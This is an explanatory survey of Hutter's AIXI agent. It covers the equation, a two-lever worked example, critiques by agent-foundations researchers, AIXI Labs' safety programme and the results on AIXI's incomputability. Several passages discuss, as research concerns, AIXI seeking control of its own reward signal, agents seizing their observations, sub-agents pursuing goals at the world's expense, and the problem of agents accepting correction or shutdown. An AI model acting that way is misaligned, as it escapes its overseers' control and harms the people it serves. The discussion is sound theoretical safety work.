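# AIXI as a test of what a complete theory of agency must deliver

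## What AIXI is and how it chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment, learns about it by acting and observing the results, and chooses each action to maximize the total reward it expects over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the definition in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it at length in a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a newer textbook account. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about its environment.

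Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation it requires. It is useful as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report to which Hutter contributed, calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

Hutter built the definition from two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, describes how an agent should plan if it already knows how its environment responds to each action. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction doesn't require that knowledge, but it covers only sequences that the observer's actions don't affect, such as the digits of pi. Hutter used Solomonoff's method to supply the knowledge that decision theory assumes. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result complete because its definition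 leaves nothing unspecified, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open.

### Actions, percepts and policies

Time runs in numbered steps. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The action could be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The reward is a single number. Rewards can be very sparse, for instance +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at every other step.

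The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. For an agent with two levers, "pull the left lever unless it gave no reward last time" is a policy.

Much of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward) assumes that the world keeps returning to a manageable number of states, so that the agent can learn what to do in each. Hutter (2007) does not make this assumption in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He considers an agent whose typical action and percept together take up about 2<sup>16</sup> bits, roughly the size of a small image, and that lives for at most about 2<sup>32</sup> (four billion) steps. There are then some 2<sup>65536</sup> possible action-percept pairs, so the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice,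 and its whole history has to serve as the state.

Hutter models the agent and environment as two computers connected by two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape, and the environment reads it. The environment then writes a percept on the other tape for the agent to read. Each also has a private work tape.

### Programs as hypotheses

In AIXI, an environment is a program that takes actions as input and produces percepts as output. The only restriction is that a percept may depend on past and present actions but not future ones. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all the programs of this kind.

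Defining "all programs" requires choosing a machine to run them. This reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Python and C can express the same computations, but in programs of different lengths.

Length matters because AIXI measures simplicity by it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine:

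$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here *U* is the reference machine, *p* is a program and ℓ(*p*) is its length. A string of one million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

Some programs fall silent. A program may print three percepts and then go on computing forever without printing a fourth, in which case the probabilities of all the possible fourth percepts add up to less than 1. A probability assignment that may fall short in this way is a semimeasure. In symbols, a semimeasure ν satisfies

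$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

so the probability that a sequence starts with *x* can be larger than the probability that it starts with *x* and then continues. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a very small example: a source of binary digits whose first digit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The missing half is the chance that no digit ever arrives.

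As Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can separate the programs that keep producing output forever from those that stop, so the class has to include both.

The missing probability affects decisions. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance, each time, of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. An agent that always chooses action 1 has an expected total of 1, while one that always chooses action 2 has an expected total of only 2/3, because it receives nothing after the interaction ends. Some researchers therefore interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation and offer another, that the missing probability represents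 ignorance about what comes next. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats semimeasures as mainly a technical device.

### The universal prior and the universal mixture

Before any evidence comes in, the agent needs a starting weight for every hypothesis. A universal prior is any set of starting weights that gives each environment in the class more than zero and adds up to at most 1. The usual choice is

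$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. Hutter traces the two halves of this idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

The weighted average of all the environments is the universal mixture, ξ:

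$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) := \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

If one environment with weight 2/3 rules a percept out, and another with weight 1/3 makes it certain, the mixture gives that percept probability 1/3.

A second way to arrive at ξ is closer to the original idea. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. If the machine's input is generated by coin flips, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs are more likely. The probability of a sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it. The two methods don't give identical probabilities, but for sequence prediction they agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff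 Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes.

ξ is an appealing stand-in for the truth because it predicts well. If some program generates the sequence, the error at each step can be measured by subtracting from 1 the probability that ξ gave to the digit that actually comes, and squaring the result. The sum of these squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 times the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. For a sequence whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 347. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the probability that ξ gives to the correct digit approaches 1. Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences with a random element, provided that a program can compute the probabilities.

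A predictor does nothing to the sequence it predicts, and an agent does. For agents Hutter starts from the case where the true environment, μ, is known. The best achievable future reward after a history *h* then obeys a recursion of the kind Bellman introduced:

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \big[\, r + V(hae) \,\big]\, \mu(e \mid ha)$$

For each action *a*, the agent averages the immediate reward *r* plus the best achievable reward afterwards over the percepts *e* that could follow. It then takes the action with the highest average. Hutter remarks that nothing in this part is new. The new step is to replace μ with ξ.

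### The equation

Written out in full for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps, that substitution gives the action at step *k*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *q* ranges over programs. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

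The innermost sum covers one complete sequence of actions and percepts, made up of the actual history so far and one imagined future. It includes the programs that print exactly those percepts when given those actions. A program that contradicts the actual history is excluded from the sum for every imagined future, so it is eliminated permanently. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way and has no separate training procedure.

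Each surviving program *q* has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>. The formula adds these weights and multiplies the sum by the bracketed term, which is the total reward in that imagined future from now until the end of the agent's life.

AIXI then plans by alternating maxima over actions with sums over percepts. The calculation starts at the last step, where it finds the best action for every history that could have led there. It then moves back one step, averages over the percepts each action might bring, assuming the agent will make the best choice afterwards, and again keeps the best action. It repeats this until it reaches the present. Chess programs search a tree of moves in much the same way, but they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses an average. The sums and maxima have to alternate in the order of events. Taking all the maxima first would commit the agent to a fixed list of actions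 with no chance to react, while taking all the sums first would let it choose its actions already knowing the future percepts.

The weights of the surviving programs do not add up to 1, and the formula does not rescale them. Rescaling would divide the value of every action by the same number, so it would not change which action has the highest value. The programs are all deterministic, though the world may not be. Hutter argues that the sum still covers random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

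### An example with two levers

In a simplified example, an agent can pull a left lever or a right lever, and only three programs exist, whereas the real sum has infinitely many. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for the left lever and 0 for the right. Program B is 3 bits long and gives 0.5 for left and 1 for right. Program C is 1 bit long and gives 0 for either.

The agent has pulled left once and received 0.5. This rules out C, even though C was the shortest program and began with the largest weight. A and B both fit the result. Their weights are 2<sup>−2</sup> = 1/4 and 2<sup>−3</sup> = 1/8, and dividing each by their total, 3/8, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

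With one step left, the agent pulls the left lever because it gives a certain reward of 0.5, while the right lever's expected reward is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 0.33.

With three steps left, the agent pulls right instead. Pulling left every time would earn a total of 1.5. If the agent pulls right first, it learns from the reward which program is true. With probability 2/3 it gets 0, which means A is true, and it switches to the left lever for 0.5 twice, a total of 1. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, which means B is true, and it stays with the right lever for a total of 3. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67, which is more than 1.5.

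| Steps left | Left first, then the best choice | Right first, then the best choice | AIXI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Left |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | Right |

Two steps happen to give an exact tie. The definition leaves ties open, and any rule for breaking them will do.

The right lever has a lower expected reward on the next pull in every row of the table. With three steps to go, the agent still pulls it because of what it will learn. Hutter did not have to add a curiosity bonus to get this behavior. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI generally favors exploring when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough.

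AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher expected reward under its prior, but another policy may well do better in the actual environment. If A is the true program, the agent with three steps left gets 1.0, when it could have had 1.5 by never pulling the right lever. If B is the true program, the agent with one step left gets 0.5, when it could have had 1.

### The choices that come before the equation

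Someone must make several choices before the equation gives an action. Hutter lists only a few, and allows any finite sets of actions and percepts, any reasonable reference machine and any large finite lifetime.

Finite sets are the least troublesome. Together with bounded rewards and a limit on how much the distant future counts, they ensure that a best action exists.

The reference machine determines the program lengths and therefore the weights. On a machine where B took 2 bits and A took 3, their probabilities would swap, and the agent would pull right even with only one step remaining (0.67 against 0.5). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that under some universal priors, and so on some reference machines, AIXI never comes to act optimally.

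Hutter regarded the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent looks, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. In the lever example, the agent's action depends on how many steps remain. A common alternative to a fixed lifetime is discounting, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, with γ between 0 and 1. For an endless run of lever pulls, staying with left is then worth 0.5/(1−γ) and trying right first is worth (1+γ)/(3(1−γ)), so trying right first is better whenever γ is above one half.

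Dropping both the lifetime and the discount does not work. Hutter considers an environment in which *s* consecutive days of unpaid work entitle the agent to *s*² days of paid holiday. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 days and then collects rewards for 100. An agent with no last day always gains by working one more day before the holiday, so it never takes the holiday and never receives any reward. Better learning would not help, because an agent that knew the rules from the start would fail in the same way. One compromise Hutter discusses is a horizon proportional to the agent's age, and he observes that people seldom plan much further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. But he was uneasy about building in such a limit from the start and preferred a discount based on Kolmogorov complexity, which lets the agent look much further ahead.

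The reward reaches the agent as part of the percept, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify what it should reward. Hutter chose this arrangement because he expected that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate what counts as good. Wyeth and Hutter show that the reward can be replaced with a utility function that scores entire histories, and the agent then maximises the expected score. The function has to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must get nearly the same score. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Their example is a button that yields utility only the first time the agent presses it, with a value of 1 − 1/*t* if that happens at step *t*. The agent should press it at some point, but waiting one more step would always have yielded more.

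## What a complete theory of agency is asked to deliver

In 2012 Hutter wrote that AIXI appeared to be the first "sound and complete" theory of a universal optimal rational agent. He defines both words differently from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only valid statements and complete if it proves all of them.

"Universal" means that AIXI is designed to work in any computable environment, deterministic or random. "Sound" means that its definition doesn't contradict itself. Avoiding contradictions was difficult in an older kind of AI system that reasoned by deduction from a large store of facts, because programmers had to keep those facts consistent.

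A complete theory of agency is fully specified, apart from the few choices that come before the equation. Many well-known theories of rational choice are incomplete in this sense. Under subjective expected utility, for example, an agent should choose the action with the best average outcome according to its own beliefs and preferences, but the theory doesn't specify either.

Hutter gave several meanings for "optimal". One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He added that AIXI combines two theories that are each optimal in their own domain, and that a variant of it eventually earns as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. He expected stronger results to follow. Three years later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.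 Even an agent that pulls the left lever forever is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal, but only because it is defined that way.

Hutter compared his theory to ZFC, the explicit list of axioms that mathematicians agreed on after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of his day in 1901. Hutter thought that AI lacked a foundation of this kind, and that researchers argued in circles because they had never agreed on what intelligence is. He also compared the status of his theory to that of string theory in physics. He considered each the most promising candidate for unifying its field, and he hoped that researchers would come to see practical AI methods as approximations to AIXI. The string theory comparison is less flattering, because physicists still disagree about whether string theory describes the actual world,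 however precisely they can state it.

A theory can therefore be complete in Hutter's sense without covering everything that people want it to explain. Hutter's survey has a long list of open questions. He imagined giving an AIXI brain to ASIMO, a humanoid robot made by Honda. Without a teacher, the robot would run out of battery. He thought it would probably improve itself, and that it probably would not tamper with its own reward if doing so led to an early death. He also asked how it would get along with another AIXI, but did not answer. Hutter saw full specification as an advantage, because the equation already determines the answers and mathematicians can try to prove what they are. But the equation may determine an answer that nobody can find, or one that rests on a false assumption about the agent's situation.

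### Solutions that assume unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of advanced agent theory. Like the frictionless ball in a physics exercise, it is unrealistic, but a student who can't picture it won't understand the more complicated cases. He also uses it to illustrate unbounded analysis, in which the researcher ignores limits on speed and memory and looks for a program that would solve the problem on an arbitrarily large computer. Someone who can't write even that program doesn't yet understand what the problem is.

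*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the standard example, chess, to explain why theory matters. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, in an essay about a famous chess-playing automaton that in fact had a person hidden inside. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, while no particular chess move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. No computer can complete that search, and it was 1997 before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. But Shannon's description gave programmers a way to say what their shortcuts were approximating.

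Trying to write the program also exposes terms that only look precise. A theorist might say that the ideal player picks the move with the greatest "goodness" and represent goodness with a Greek letter. When the theorist has to write the function that computes goodness, it becomes obvious that the term was never defined.

AIXI does well by this standard, although Yudkowsky notes that even a very large ordinary computer could not run it. Running it would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. AIXI is also a solution only for an agent outside its environment. If the agent could drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, the equation would still assume that AIXI will choose every later action. A theorist could add a term for "the expected cost of damage to the agent's own hardware", but without a rule for calculating it, the term would be no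 better than the chess player's "goodness".

Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove a problem without solving it. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor smarter than itself. With enough computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would ever do. But then the agent must be more powerful than the successor, which leaves unanswered the original question of how to trust something smarter. The usual response is to add the requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without working out all of its actions in advance.

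### What researchers want beyond AIXI

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, wanted a theory that would justify confidence in AI systems smarter than people. They thought this required knowing exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. Researchers can work on stating the problem before the system exists. Soares and Fallenstein divided this work into four topics.

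One requirement is realistic world-models. AIXI's possible worlds are all programs, weighted by simplicity. But if the agent is part of the world, the only possible worlds are those that contain the agent. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no definition of that set and no simplicity prior over it.

Goals raise a related difficulty. Suppose an agent's goal is to create as much diamond as possible, where diamond means a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's best model of the world might be a program that simulates quantum physics and has no variables for atoms, so the agent needs some way to locate diamonds in it. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its reward arrives as a number, but this makes it likely to look for ways to take control of the number. Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, averages a policy's expected reward over all computable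 environments, weighted by a universal prior. Soares and Fallenstein considered it the right type of definition, but for the same reason they thought it would give high scores to agents that seize control of their own observations.

A complete theory of agency is also asked to address decision theory. A deterministic agent will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself must make the same choice as the copy. If it treats the copy's choice as fixed when comparing its own options, it betrays, and so does the copy.

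Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty. They describe a box containing an elaborate machine, with one opening where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. A person may know the machine's complete design and still not know which opening the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of every hypothesis. AIXI is an extreme case of this assumption, since its definition uses the output of every program.

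The remaining topic is how an agent can reason about smarter successors. An agent might try to prove that its successor is reliable on the grounds that both reason by the same rules. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't use the most direct form of this proof.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what AIXI leaves out with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world, which contains her, is too big for her to model in detail and can change her. AIXI describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant use it partly as a foil, but also as inspiration, because they feel they really understand how Alexei works and would like to understand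 Emmy equally well. Their list of open problems overlaps with the earlier one and adds conflict inside the agent, which can't arise in AIXI because it has no parts that could conflict. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to raise money, which might then pursue money at the world's expense.

Vanessa Kosoy's research program treats AIXI as a first draft. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from it and lists five problems:

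- It ignores limits on computation.
- It comes with no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment.
- It can value only what it directly observes.
- It measures simplicity from the agent's own point of view.
- It describes ideal agents and gives no way to recognize the imperfect agents that exist.

Her fourth point concerns how simplicity is measured. Physicists call a theory simple when it has short equations for particles or fields. AIXI instead measures simplicity by the length of a program that outputs the agent's own percepts. For a person, this would be like writing the laws of physics as equations for the colors at each point on the retina, which would be extremely complicated.

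Kosoy does not object to AIXI's reliance on expected reward or utility. Mathematicians have derived expected utility from a few plausible assumptions about rational preference, and critics often attack these assumptions one at a time. Kosoy treats the derivations as evidence for expected utility, but gives more weight to the large body of successful work that relies on it, including control theory and game theory. She would judge a theory of agency the same way, by how much it explains and how well it fits with other knowledge, so full specification alone would count for little.

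### Six requirements

Most of these demands reduce to six requirements, and AIXI has a known difficulty with each.

| A theory of agency should | The difficulty for AIXI |
|---|---|
| be usable by an agent with finite means | No computer can work out its next action exactly |
| reach conclusions that don't depend on an arbitrary choice | A bad reference machine can make it misbehave drastically |
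| supply an objective standard for comparing agents | Its intelligence score depends on the reference machine |
| guarantee success | It may never try an action that would have paid more |
| apply to agents inside the world | It has no hypothesis in which its own hardware computes its actions |
| apply to worlds that contain other such agents | A world with a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses |

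Kosoy's first requirement is that the theory cover agents with limited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same requirement through logical uncertainty, since only a reasoner with limited time can know how a machine works without knowing what it will do. Hutter exempts the definition itself from this requirement, calling AIXI more a theory than an algorithm and leaving approximation as a separate task. Researchers disagree about whether there is any clean theory of agents with limited computing power.

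The requirement about arbitrary choices comes from the mathematics that AIXI is built on. A program written for one reference machine can run on another if a fixed-length interpreter is added. If the interpreters in both directions are at most 1,000 bits long, switching machines changes no object's Kolmogorov complexity by more than 1,000 bits. That can still multiply or divide a hypothesis's starting weight by 2<sup>1000</sup>, but a predictor overcomes this with enough data. Leike and Hutter point out that nobody has proved a comparable result for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues are less strict, and suggest that someone could pick the reference machine deliberately, as a mild way of fitting the agent to our world, or make up for a poor choice by collecting as much data as possible. Either option gives up part of Hutter's original ambition, an agent that needs no prior knowledge of its environment.

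Hutter is the strongest advocate of an objective standard. In 2012 he argued that a formal measure of intelligence not modeled on humans would let researchers compare rival approaches and see whether the field was making progress. But Leike and Hutter later concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Kosoy adds that the score depends on a choice of what to reward. Genewein and colleagues mention a more basic objection, that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to build useful systems in this one.

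That objection is close to Kosoy's reason for wanting guarantees. An agent that does well on average across all possible universes may still do badly in the only universe anyone observes. She wants a proof that, in each environment of some broad class, the agent eventually acts as well as if it had known the environment from the start. She thinks human evolution is evidence that intelligence involves something like this, because people were selected for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can design rockets. No agent can have such a guarantee in every environment, because some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy blames this on how theorists usually define the guarantees rather than on AIXI, and Hutter had already remarked that some notions of optimality are too strong for any agent to satisfy.

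AIXI's defenders concede much of the case for requiring a theory of agency to cover agents inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AIXI approaches the world like a person playing a video game, and that a real artificial agent should presumably know that its computations obey the laws of physics. But they doubt a proposal at the other extreme, in which the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They suspect that this assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, is more skeptical of the requirement itself. He thinks it may matter less if AI improves gradually, by speeding up software engineering, than if a single agent rewrites its own code. He is also not confident that embedded agency is the right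 way to frame the remaining problems.

Kosoy wants guarantees for both single agents and groups, because much of what matters in the world is interaction between agents. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theory of real agents has to allow for other agents that may be following a similar policy. Hutter never claimed that AIXI could do this. His definition covers computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

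Two of the demands, for goals that refer to the world instead of to percepts and for a way to trust smarter successors, do not fit neatly under any of the six requirements. A theory could meet all six and still describe an agent that cares only about its reward signal.

### The defense of AIXI as an idealization

AIXI's defenders can reply that an idealization doesn't have to satisfy the whole list. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is well understood but isn't enough to build a modern combustion engine. Kosoy uses a similar comparison to explain why she wants a theory at all. In her version, an engineer who understands heat, work and entropy thinks more clearly about engines, even without doing calculations.

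In 2026 Cole Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a non-profit that models the dangers of advanced AI, and possible protections against them, as variants of AIXI. It plans to then test the results on agents built from language models. AIXI Labs is based in London and has a core team of three, with Hutter as research director, according to its job advertisement. According to its founding announcement, Wyeth has provisionally adopted a "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to act as people intend.

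The argument for "minimal" depends on the problem of irreversible mistakes. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from anything it does, so it can learn by trying everything. A superintelligent agent can't safely learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them. It has to infer this from other experience, while its human teachers are still correcting it and without interfering with their corrections. AIXI Labs argues that only a model of highly general agents can represent this problem. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with permanent traps, and its prior determines how it generalizes to actions it has never tried.

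Showing that AIXI is rich enough is harder. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda includes the problem of designing an agent that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down. AIXI's equation would need to be extended to represent such a change to the agent. AIXI Labs's own open problems include how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays, Wyeth proposes to state AIXI's supposed failures as theorems within the theory. He expects that many of them can be repaired there or never arise in practice.

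A commenter on the announcement raised a different objection, that developers use reward to convey the behavior they want, whereas AIXI treats the reward itself as the goal. The commenter wrote that mathematicians may well be able to define a series of learning agents that approaches AIXI, but that this is no reason to believe the systems companies train will approach it too. AIXI Labs believes that powerful agents with long-term goals converge toward some version of AIXI, though it says the claim needs a more rigorous argument.

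A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its developers rewarded, a problem known as inner misalignment, whereas AIXI pursues reward by definition. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn where its rewards come from. If its prior gives too much weight to a false hypothesis about this, AIXI could persistently act on that hypothesis, and its behavior might closely resemble that of a trained system with the wrong goal. He was unsure whether the resemblance is deep enough to be useful.

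AIXI Labs also explains why it does not start with agents that real computers can run. It says it would study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for such general environments if any existed. But a guarantee of efficiency has to cover the hardest cases, and AI has historically progressed by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Deep learning works this way, and AIXI Labs thinks a safety theory built directly on provably efficient algorithms would in effect have to replace deep learning.

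## Case 1: computing AIXI's next action

AIXI's equation determines the agent's action for every history, apart from ties, but no computer program can compute that action in general. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that AIXI's degree of incomputability depends on seemingly minor details of its definition.

### Why no program can do it

To use the equation, a computer has to add up the weights of all the programs that print a particular sequence of percepts. It can run each program and add the program's weight to the total if it prints the sequence. But a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print the next percept one step later, or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle questions of this kind.

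A computer can still approximate the correct value by running all the programs in turn, a little at a time, and adding each program's weight as soon as it has printed the sequence. The total never falls and converges to the correct value, but the computer can't determine how much weight is still to be added.

In the lever example, programs A and B both fit a reward of 0.5 for the left lever. If B is fast and A is slow, the computer will have only B's output for a long time. Under B the right lever gives 1 and the left lever 0.5, so with one step remaining the computer's provisional answer is to pull the right lever. When A prints the reward, the answer switches to the left lever. The real sum has infinitely many programs, so another switch is always possible.

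This does not rule out a shortcut, since some program might find the right action without calculating the sums. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such program exists. Suppose a program P did output AIXI's action for every history. We could then write an environment that runs P to predict the agent's next action. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what P predicts, and 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. Because P is a program, this environment is one too, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight *w*.

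In this environment AIXI always does what P predicts, so it never receives any reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, so the reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below *w* (on a scale where 1 means a reward of 1 at every step). But every percept so far has matched this environment, so the environment's weight is still at least *w*, and in this environment a single deviation would bring a reward of 1 forever. Deviating is therefore worth at least *w*, more than AIXI expects from its own policy. That contradicts the definition of AIXI, so P can't exist. The proof works for every reference machine.

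For a single fixed lifetime, AIXI's actions are technically computable, because only finitely many histories can occur and some program contains a finite table of the right actions. But nobody has a general way to find the table's entries. Leike and Hutter rule out this solution by requiring one program that works for every lifetime.

### Degrees of incomputability

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate when the question is stated in terms that a computer can check. "Does this program ever stop?" needs one "there is", since it means "Is there a step at which the program stops?" "Does this program print forever?" needs both, since it means "For every number *n*, is there a step by which the program has printed *n* symbols?"

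| Level | What an ordinary computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ (computable) | Give the right answer and stop | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | Confirm a "yes", but possibly wait forever if the answer is "no" | Does this program ever stop? |
| Δ₂ (limit-computable) | Revise its guess until it settles on the right answer, without knowing that it has settled | Does exactly one of these two programs ever stop? |
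| Π₂ | In general, not even that | Does this program go on printing forever? |

Δ₃, the next level up, contains the questions that a computer with a halting oracle could settle by revising its guesses, and Δ₄ requires a stronger oracle.

Limit-computable questions are the hardest that an ordinary computer can approach by revising its guesses. For example, to find out whether a program stops, a computer can guess "no" and change the guess to "yes" if it does. The final guess is always right, but a user can never be sure that a "no" is final. Computer scientists call this kind of method an anytime algorithm, because a user can interrupt it at any time and get a provisional answer. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

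Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Solomonoff's method of prediction meets this standard. The probability it gives to a sequence is a total that only rises as more programs finish. To predict the next digit, a computer divides the total for the longer sequence by the total for the sequence so far. Both totals keep rising, so the ratio can move up or down, but it converges.

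No program can compute these predictions exactly. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence, always choosing a next digit whose predicted probability is at most 50%. The method would then give the first *t* digits a probability of at most 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. But the program that generates the sequence has a fixed starting weight, and the probability of those digits can never fall below that weight. If the weight is 2<sup>−20</sup>, for example, the two bounds contradict each other after 21 digits.

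Removing the programs that eventually stop printing, so that no probability is lost, makes the predictions harder to compute. For any Π₂ question, Leike and Hutter write a program that prints a certain string and then adds a zero each time it verifies another case. It prints forever only if the answer is yes. They then build a reference machine on which the string and its mirror image, with zeros and ones swapped, have equal probability unless that program prints forever. Anyone who could approximate the two probabilities could answer the question, so the predictions on this machine are not limit-computable.

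### Exact actions and nearly best ones

If rewards are never negative, the expected reward of each action is also a ratio of two rising totals, at least for an agent with a finite lifetime, so it is limit-computable. Picking the action with the highest expected reward is harder because of ties. With two steps left in the lever example, both levers are worth exactly 1.00. A computer has only estimates of these values, perhaps 0.998 for left and 0.997 for right, and later 0.9991 and 0.9994. Either lever is a good choice, but the computer's choice may alternate between them forever. A rule such as "pull left in a tie" doesn't help, because the computer can't determine from its estimates that the values are equal.

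In the worst case, ties are very hard to detect. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, one action gives a certain reward of 1. The other gives an expected reward of 1 if every program on an infinite list eventually stops, and less if any runs forever. If an agent prefers the second action in a tie, its choice would reveal whether all the programs stop, which is a Π₂ question.

The remedy is to accept a small error. A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its expected reward is less than ε below the best achievable. An agent that only needs to be ε-optimal can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching, so an ε-optimal version of finite-lifetime AIXI is limit-computable for every reference machine. The permitted error can also shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

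Allowing an error in the value of the chosen action does not always make the action computable. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that waits for a signal identifying some program. After the signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program eventually stops, and otherwise the environment produces no further output. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so an agent allowed an error of 1/9 must still choose the better one, and its choice shows whether the program stops.

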